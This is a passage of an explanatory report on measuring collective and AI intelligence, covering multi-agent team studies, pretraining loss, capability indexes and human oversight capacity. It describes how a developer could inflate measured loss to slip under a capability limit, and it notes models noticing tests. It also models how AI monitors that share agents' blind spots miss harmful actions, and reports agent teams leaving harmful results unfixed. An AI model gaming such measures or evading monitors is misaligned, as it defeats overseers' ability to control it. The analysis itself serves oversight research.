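The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for *c*, a general factor that also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how well members worked together was about twice as important for predicting *c* as their individual skill. The analysis addresses the complaint about small samples, but not the one about independence, because Woolley and Malone co-wrote it.

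*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, found that a three-part model of collective memory, attention and reasoning explained data from 22 studies better than the alternatives. The model is hierarchical, so it can still include a general factor above the three parts, but two groups with the same total may have quite different strengths.

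The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that groups differ in general ability. Groups that do well on one structured task tend to do well on others, and *c* helps predict later performance. In Rowe and colleagues' analysis, the average correlation between *c* and performance on outside tasks was 0.26, so *c* accounts for about 7 percent of the variation between groups on those tasks.

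The claim that *c* is a better guide to group performance than members' intelligence has much weaker support. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between average IQ and performance on those tasks, but from just five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance gave an average correlation of 0.28, slightly higher than the figure for *c*.

### One civilization is not a sample

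To calculate *c*, researchers need many groups that have taken the same tests, because the factor comes from correlations between test scores across groups. A group's score gives its position relative to the others. We have only one civilization, so there are no correlations to calculate and no average to compare it with.

Testing countries instead would provide a sample, but the results, like IQ scores, would only show how countries compare with one another, not how much they had all improved. Countries also share textbooks, medicines and software, so a small country may do well on a test because of discoveries made elsewhere.

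Using decades as the sample can't distinguish a civilization's general ability from anything else that grew over the same period. Suppose a historian scores each decade of the twentieth century on steel production, life expectancy and number of scientific papers. All three rose, so they are highly correlated, and a statistician would find one dominant factor. But plastic waste rose too, and it would fit that factor just as well.

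The tests are also too short to include much of what makes a civilization capable, such as courts, schools and supply chains. Five strangers in a laboratory can finish a puzzle in an afternoon without them.

### Rising IQ scores and their fall in Norway

IQ tests do allow one comparison across time, because people can still take old tests. The political scientist James Flynn compared the scores of Americans who had taken two IQ tests standardized in different years. They scored higher on the older test, so the earlier population had set an easier standard. In 1984, Flynn calculated that average performance in the United States had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers now call such gains the *Flynn effect*. In a 2015 meta-analysis of almost four million people in 31 countries, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek found an average gain of about 2.8 points a decade.

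If average IQ rises 28 points over a century, an average person at the end would have scored better than about 97 percent of people at the beginning. By the later standards, the average person at the beginning would have had an IQ of 72, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability.

Flynn didn't believe that most people's grandparents had been so limited. He argued that schools and modern jobs had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which are useful skills that IQ tests require. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns credit is that both are mammals. Scores rose about twice as fast on tests of abstract reasoning as on tests of acquired knowledge, which supports Flynn's explanation.

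In some countries, the gains have since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian men's scores on a test for military service. The average rose for men born between 1962 and 1975, then fell by about seven points a generation for those born up to 1991. Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers and found that the differences between them reproduced both the rise and the fall. Brothers should show no decline if scores fell because less able parents were having more children, or because of immigration. The cause must therefore be something that changes within families over time, such as schooling, media or how seriously young men take the test.

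The later cohorts took the test at about 18, mostly between the early 1990s and 2010. During those years, Norwegians gained access to the internet, mobile phones and many new medical treatments. So a country's capabilities can grow greatly while its young men's intelligence test scores fall, because people rely on knowledge and tools that the test does not measure.

### The collective brain

Anthropologists have a theory of where this additional ability comes from. In their view, people in a large and well-connected society draw on a *collective brain*, a stock of skills that people learn from one another and that nobody could have invented alone. Joseph Henrich proposed a mathematical model of the process in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. The average skill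 then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* describes how much a typical copy loses, and *β* describes how widely the copies vary. The logarithm appears because the best of many copies tends to be better than the best of a few. Skill increases only if *N* exceeds *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). This threshold is about 1,700 learners if *α* is eight times *β*, and about 4,600 for a harder skill with *α* nine times *β*.

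Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population was perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived. By then, the Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In the model, a population of this size can keep simple skills but gradually loses difficult ones, even if everyone is as intelligent as before.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) tested whether larger populations have more kinds of tools by counting the kinds that ten Pacific island societies used to collect food from the sea. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. If the pattern between these two islands held generally, a population ten times as large would have about twice as many kinds of tools. Islands with more outside contact tended to have more kinds than expected for their population. But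 the data vary a lot. Yap had more than twice as many kinds as the Trobriand Islands, even though its population was only 60 percent as large.

Experiments support the idea that connections between people help a group build skills. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues asked volunteers to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar editing software and leave advice for the next volunteers. Some people could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. After ten generations, skill had improved greatly among people with five teachers but not among those with one. More connection isn't always better, though. Maxime Derex and Boyd found in 2016 that partly separated groups could develop more complex solutions than fully connected ones, because fully connected groups settled too early on the same approach.

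Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in technology. They questioned whether people really copy the most skilled member of their society, and pointed out that hunter-gatherers' tools elsewhere often vary with the environment rather than with population size. Archaeologists also dispute Henrich's account of Tasmania, where people may have given up fishing because hunting was a better use of their time. Defenders of the population explanation reply that studies on continents usually lack data on contact between neighboring groups. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the evidence for it comes from ten islands and the comparisons against it are disputed.

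Abilities seem to depend on how people learn from one another, even if the effect of population size is small. But the theory gives no simple way to calculate a society's total intelligence from its population. In Henrich's model, each tenfold increase in population (*N*) adds the same amount to the change in skill per generation, and that amount depends on the variation between learners (*β*). A million identical copies of an AI model that all learned the same thing in the same way would increase *N* without increasing *β*.

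### Formulas for a society's intelligence

A few researchers have tried to write down a society's intelligence directly. Szuba (1999), in *A formal definition of the phenomenon of collective intelligence*, proposed a social IQ, or *IQS*. In Szuba's model, facts, rules and goals are "molecules" that move about partly at random, and when suitable ones meet, they combine into a conclusion. *IQS* is the probability that a society completes a given chain of reasoning in a given time. In simplified notation:

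$$\mathrm{IQS}(n,t) = \Pr(T_n \le t)$$

*T* is the time the society needs for a chain of *n* steps, and *t* is the deadline. The definition covers people, ants and machines, and it has a true zero. But the ratio between two societies' scores depends on the deadline. Suppose one society has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem each month and another has a 5 percent chance. After one month, the first has twice the *IQS* of the second. After five years, both have probably solved the problem, and the ratio is 1.05.

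To apply the formula to a real society, someone would have to represent its knowledge and rules of reasoning as molecules and specify how often they meet. *Computational Model of Collective Intelligence* outlines how to do this for economics, with atoms for basic terms such as money and production. This can work for a simplified simulation, but nobody has this information for a country.

Shour (2009), in *A theory of intelligence*, starts from solved problems. If one society solves twice as many problems a year as another, Shour counts it as having literally twice the problem-solving capacity. In the theory's simplest form, the growth rate of a society's solved problems is

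$$r = m \times \log_S(P) \times \log_{S'}(K)$$

where *m* is the rate at which a person with no society or language could solve problems, *P* is the population, and *K* is the number of problems already solved. *S* is the average number of steps between two people in the social network, often called degrees of separation, and *S′* is the same for the network of ideas. Shour derives the logarithms by comparing the spread of information through a network with the spread of energy through a gas, hence the name "network entropy".

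With eight billion people and an average of six degrees of separation, the population term is about 12.7. With half as many people it is 12.3, so the formula implies that doubling the population makes a society only 3 percent more capable. But the formula fails for small groups. In a family of four who all talk to one another, the average distance is one step, so the formula requires a logarithm to base 1, which doesn't exist. As the average distance approaches one, the predicted advantage from networking grows without limit.

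Shour estimates from rising IQ scores, the growth of English vocabulary and improvements in lighting efficiency that society's ability to solve problems grows 3.41 percent a decade. At that rate, a civilization would take about 675 years to become ten times as capable. But the estimate depends heavily on the data. Shour's method gives about 2 percent a decade for Nordhaus's lighting figures if we start with the Babylonian oil lamp, and about 30 percent if we start with the bulb of 1883. IQ scores also have no true zero, so they can't give a percentage growth rate.

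Williams's *Defining and Quantifying an Exponential Increase in General Problem-Solving Ability Within Groups* defines *c* as the volume of "conceptual space" that a group can cover per unit of time. An IQ of 200 corresponds to 200 units of volume. This definition makes "ten times as intelligent" easy to express, but it assumes that IQ has a natural zero and that distances between ideas can be measured.

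Few researchers have adopted any of these formulas, probably because each one needs a quantity that nobody knows how to measure. Shour explicitly leaves aside what counts as a single solved problem, so two people could apply the same formula to the same society and get very different results.

### One AI agent against nine

Researchers can create a group of AI agents, give it a task, and then run it again with more members or different rules, which is impossible with civilizations. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, with one copy as project manager and eight as programmers. They ran most versions of each programming task about 30 times, with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

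One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

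Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's result on one team task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

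A program that treats fewer patients also saves more money, so the teams were not simply less capable. But they don't seem to have chosen this trade-off carefully. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, tested the whole less often, and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety in the sepsis task. That gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

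Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the team's sepsis score by 26 points, and combining this with a written safety specification raised it by 32. The team then did slightly better than the single agent, with the same model and number of agents as before.

### Agents that work for different people

The nine agents shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but depend on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared such teams with a *coordinator*, one agent that serves everybody. The table gives the percentage of the best possible result that Claude Opus 5 achieved in three of the settings, or for the clinic, the percentage of urgent cases it handled successfully:

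| Setting | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64 | 30 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Programmers share a queue for new code | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Patients compete for clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 95 |

In the fourth setting, people ordered food or booked trips together. The coordinator fulfilled one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

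Adding agents could reduce the number that did any work. In the computing setting, an average of 2.6 of Claude Sonnet 5's agents (66 percent) acted in teams of four, but only 1.6 (10 percent) did in teams of 16. More communication didn't always help either. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another succeeded in 81 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for those that could, across the runs available for both setups. Agents that couldn't send messages could still share information through patients' notes.

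The remedies differed between settings. The computing teams improved when a leader ranked the jobs by value, and the clinic teams improved when given three instructions, such as not sending urgent patients elsewhere. For group orders, a leader made almost no difference, but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages helped. With these changes, the teams often outperformed the coordinator, so their earlier poor results came largely from how they were organized. A forecaster who knows only the model and the number of copies therefore can't predict what a team will achieve.

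Large teams do succeed at some tasks. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents together for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem. Those agents shared one goal, unlike agents competing for a clinic's last appointment. But even when agents share a goal, more coordination can make a team less accurate. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a study of 260 team designs in which this happened on tasks where each step depends on the one before.

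Agents can also get in one another's way because they think alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents based on a GPT model choose between two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. For this decision, the effective number of independent minds was close to one. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In a mixed group of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

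## Single scores for AI models

How much a team of AI agents achieves depends partly on how it is organized. Developers avoid that complication by scoring one model at a time. The debate about limits in late 2026 centered on two such scores. *Pretraining loss* is a model's average error in predicting text, and a *capability index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks.

### Prediction as a test

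Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In the second stage, which is mostly *reinforcement learning*, developers reward it for results such as correct answers and working programs. Pretraining loss describes the model after the first stage only.

To calculate it, developers give the model a text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the remaining steps, which are to take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For a text of four tokens, the calculation might look like this:

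| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.15 |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

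A model can predict many tokens from spelling and grammar alone, but others require more. To predict what follows "37 × 43 =", a model has to multiply, and to predict the line that repairs a faulty program, it helps to know what the program is for. A model that keeps getting better at prediction must therefore pick up many skills.

Prediction is also equivalent to compression. If a model gives a token a probability of one half, a computer using the model can store that token in one bit, while a token with a probability of one eighth takes three bits, so better predictions produce smaller files (Greene, *Compression and Intelligence*, 2026). In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found that a language model trained mainly on text compressed images and recorded speech better than the standard formats PNG and FLAC, not counting the size of the model. This suggests that some of what the model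 learned was very general. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

### OpenAI's published scores

Pachocki's November 2026 essay published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. The company had tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training so that no model could memorize it. Loss also has no maximum score for models to reach within a year or two. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

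GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning models write before they answer.

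He concedes that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear in that range, and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current auditing methods to get worse and models to notice more often that they are being tested. These admissions support his argument for caution, but they weaken the case for loss as a measure of ability. OpenAI can extrapolate loss, but nobody can reliably translate it into what a model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

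The published scores show an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

This doesn't mean AI progress became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, almost entirely because of reinforcement learning and other later training. The multiple is so large partly because the baseline is a period when most of the progress didn't show up in the loss.

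The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. He has also objected that newer models train on more code, which could make them better at predicting code without making them better in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for that.

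Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* makes Ord's objection about code less likely to matter. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on program code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. However, only OpenAI could run the same check on its own models.

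### From 0.99 to 0.76

The loss at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems is 0.23 lower than GPT-3.5's. We can turn that difference into several multiples:

| Quantity | At a loss of 0.99 | At a loss of 0.76 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.99 | 0.76 | 23 percent lower |
| Perplexity | 2.69 | 2.14 | 21 percent lower |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 37 percent | 47 percent | 1.26 times as high |
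| Typical probability of a correct passage of 100 tokens | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻³³ | 10 billion times as high |

All four rows describe the same improvement. "Typical" means the geometric mean. The last row looks so large only because a small advantage on each token compounds over a hundred tokens. Loss has a true zero, so "23 percent lower" correctly describes prediction errors, but it doesn't measure how much the model's ability changed. On open mathematical problems there may be no multiple at all, because GPT-3.5 probably couldn't have solved them in any number of attempts.

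Even the percentage is hard to interpret, because the loss also can't reach zero. Programmers choose names and write comments that no mind could predict with certainty, so some loss would remain however intelligent the model was. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated this floor at about 1.7 for the ordinary text they used. The floor for OpenAI's code must be much lower, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 0.6, the avoidable loss would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.16, or by 59 percent. If it were 0.7, the avoidable loss would have fallen by 79 percent, and Pachocki's next range would be close to the limit of what pretraining can achieve.

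Whether scaling laws fit Altman's logarithmic rule depends on how we count falls in loss. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, and colleagues found in 2020 that each tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. If we count every 11 percent fall as one step of intelligence, each tenfold increase in resources adds an equal step, as Altman wrote. If we count absolute falls in loss instead, each step is smaller than the last. Scaling laws don't show which way of counting matches intelligence.

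### Combining benchmarks into one index

A capability index is based on what finished models can do, so it includes the effects of later training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's public index. The method resembles *item response theory*, which testing companies use to compare students who answered different questions. In that theory, the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and statisticians estimate both ability and difficulty from the pattern of answers.

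Ho and colleagues apply this idea to models and benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. This helps compare early models with current ones, because the benchmarks that separated models in 2023 are now too easy, and today's would have given every early model a score of zero.

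Ratios between capabilities are not meaningful, because the zero is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues placed it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so GPT-5 seems 1.66 times as capable. If they had placed the zero at the capability of Claude 2.0, which is 1.40, GPT-5 would seem more than six times as capable as GPT-4. The scale is an interval scale, because the formula fits the scores equally well if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by a constant and adjust *α* to match.

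We can get a ratio from the odds of success, but it depends on the benchmark's *α*. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the odds by about 3 when *α* is 1, about 8 when it is 2, and about 67 when it is 4. Ho and colleagues also found that the index predicts METR's time horizons well. By their conversion, GPT-5's time horizon is 48 times as long as GPT-4's. The multiple for the same two models therefore ranges from 1.66 to 67, even though neither their capabilities nor the method of estimating them changed.

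The scale's equal steps depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve for simplicity, and a different curve could stretch parts of the scale without changing the order of the models. The top of the scale is least certain because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, which probably makes those benchmarks look harder than they are.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues write is "of course not the case". In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The assumption still works fairly well. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that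 a single factor explains around 80 percent of the variance in models' benchmark scores, compared with 30 to 50 percent for people's intelligence tests. But part of the 80 percent probably comes from comparing old, small models with new, large ones. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so their scores rise together, as steel production and life expectancy did in the twentieth century.

An interval scale is often enough for forecasting, because it can show whether progress is accelerating. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Explaining a change in that rate is harder. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled in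 late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have expanded the same kind of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, METR attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. METR had internal data that he lacked, but the public index is consistent with both explanations.

OpenAI's acceleration also appears earlier on the index than in pretraining loss. It came in 2024 on the index, when the loss was almost flat, and in early 2026 in the loss. A limit tied to loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration almost completely.

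### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three faults in using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register what models learn from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares it with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic adapted this index from Epoch AI's and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists his figures for four OpenAI models:

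| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, as measured by their loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

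These figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but loss is still relevant. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which it didn't train this way, the model with the lower loss also scores ten points higher. Better pretraining and better reinforcement learning both seem to raise capability, but loss measures only the effect of pretraining.

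Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the number by changing the mixture of training data or the format of the test. Under a limit, a developer would want the loss to look high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never outputs it. Its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

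A developer could cheat more subtly, and just as effectively, by moving a tenth of every real token's probability to a meaningless token. This would raise the loss by 0.105, the negative logarithm of 0.9. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of 0.785 and appear well short of Pachocki's next range. The developer could undo the change with one line of code when the model was in use. An inspector with access to the model could easily detect this trick. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and thinks regulators' scrutiny might deter cheating.

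The third objection is that developers who can't lower the loss any further will put more of their staff and chips into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards models for results, and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Lorica reports that Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so a model trained after the limit was lifted might improve very suddenly.

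Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. He fitted the Epoch AI index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 as a function of release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model. At the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress from everything except pretraining was therefore 52 percent as fast as total progress, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent.

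If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow it less because the developers in Ivanov's data had no cap to work around. Halving the pace would still be a considerable effect for such a simple rule. Pachocki also allowed for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's objections apply more to a limit based on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan wants to track several things together, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

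### Comparing one laboratory with another

A shared limit also requires scores that are comparable across companies, and these aren't yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable than the other's. Kaplan says outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that solve open problems, though the two models are equally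 good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't difficult. An independent body could deal with the other problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, considers loss easy to manipulate and would prefer to limit computing power. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, writing in a personal capacity, says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for this, but a limit on computing power wouldn't.

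Cotra, also quoted by Mowshowitz, calls perplexity a natural quantity to track and to build limits around, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. Mowshowitz agrees that it is highly useful, though it covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. For now he cares mostly about how each company's own scores change over time. That seems the right use for it, because a sudden fall in one company's perplexity is a good reason to look closely at its next model, even if it is unclear what the absolute level means.

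### What a model score leaves out

OpenAI's proposed limits concern how smart AI becomes "relative to people", and loss is a strange way to compare them. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token and found them consistently worse than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI overtook people before GPT-3.5 existed, but people can write a good program without being able to guess which word another programmer will choose next. A benchmark index is a better comparison because people can take the same tests. Still, a person may fail a medical exam and solve a visual puzzle that defeats a model with a medical expert's score, so a single formula would not fit both well.

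The number of copies of a model that are running doesn't affect either score. A company could run its best model on ten times as many chips, or move most of its work to a cheaper model that scores ten points lower, and get far more done. A limit on the score would not restrict either change.

These scores also leave out speed. A model that solves a problem in a minute gets the same benchmark result as one that takes a day, unless the test has a time limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect how well a model uses tools, and an index reflects it only partly. Raschka distinguishes the knowledge a model gains in pretraining from the later training that lets it use that knowledge, and from the *harness*, the software through which it searches files, runs programs and checks its work. Many of the benchmark results that Ho and colleagues collected came from outside sources that used different harnesses,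 so some differences between models' scores may be due to the software.

Neither score includes the people who work with the model. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December 2026 that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research program. If models began to set the research agenda, a civilization's research would change enormously, but the model's loss might not change at all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Nobody could work out these facts about an organization from a model's score.

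## Judging whether AI is outpacing human oversight

Whether AI is outpacing human oversight depends on how much AI work needs checking and how much people can check. We can compare these amounts only in the same units, such as actions per day or hours of work. A model's score measures neither amount, and people can keep up as the score rises if their checking tools improve too.

### Coverage, detection and time

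Oversight capacity has three parts. *Coverage* is the share of consequential AI actions that somebody checks. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful actions that a checker recognizes as harmful. The *time to intervene* is how long people need to stop or undo a harmful action.

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 1 percent of these are harmful. People review 2,000 actions chosen at random and catch 70 percent of the harmful ones they see. They will see about 20 of the 100 harmful actions and catch 14, so 86 get through. In general,

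$$\text{harmful actions that get through} = N h\,(1 - c\,d)$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *h* is the harmful share, *c* is coverage and *d* is the detection rate. The table shows what happens when the agents become twice as active:

| Situation | Actions | Harmful | Reviewed | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review a sample | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 14 | 86 |
| Twice the actions, same reviewers | 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 14 | 186 |
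| AI reviewers check everything, independent errors | 20,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 140 | 60 |
| AI reviewers share half of the agents' blind spots | 20,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 70 | 130 |

With the same human reviewers, the number of harmful actions that get through more than doubles from 86. Their share of all actions rises only from 0.86 to 0.93 percent, so a company that published the share would seem to have kept up. To keep the number at 86, people would have to review about 16,300 actions a day, eight times as many as before.

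AI reviewers can check everything, which brings the number of harmful actions that get through down to 60. But this assumes that their errors are independent of the errors they are checking. An agent may take a harmful action because it misjudges the situation, and a reviewer based on the same model may misjudge it the same way. If the reviewers miss half of the harmful actions for this reason and catch 70 percent of the rest, 130 get through. The company might not notice, because the reviewers could still catch 70 percent of the faults in a test that people wrote.

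The figure of 60 is also correct only if the company blocks everything its AI reviewers flag. If people decide which flagged actions to block, false alarms add to their work. AI reviewers that wrongly flag 2 percent of the harmless actions produce 536 flags a day, including the correct ones, which people can handle. At 10 percent they produce 2,120, more than the 2,000 actions people have time to check. If people recognize only 70 percent of the harmful actions among the flags, they stop 98, and 102 get through.

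Choosing which actions to review can help as much as reviewing more of them. If the riskiest 2,000 of the original 10,000 actions contained 60 of the 100 harmful ones, reviewing only those 2,000 would catch 42 harmful actions, and 58 would get through instead of 86.

Catching a harmful action too late doesn't help much. A reviewer may find a faulty line of code weeks before anyone runs it, but may have only seconds to stop a payment. Agents also build on their earlier work. During an eight-hour delay, an agent that acts once a minute takes 480 more actions, and one ten times as fast takes 4,800. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent two months posting on a German wiki. If overseers took two months to respond, detecting every harmful action would still give little protection against harm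 that spreads quickly.

### Overseers that are weaker than the AI

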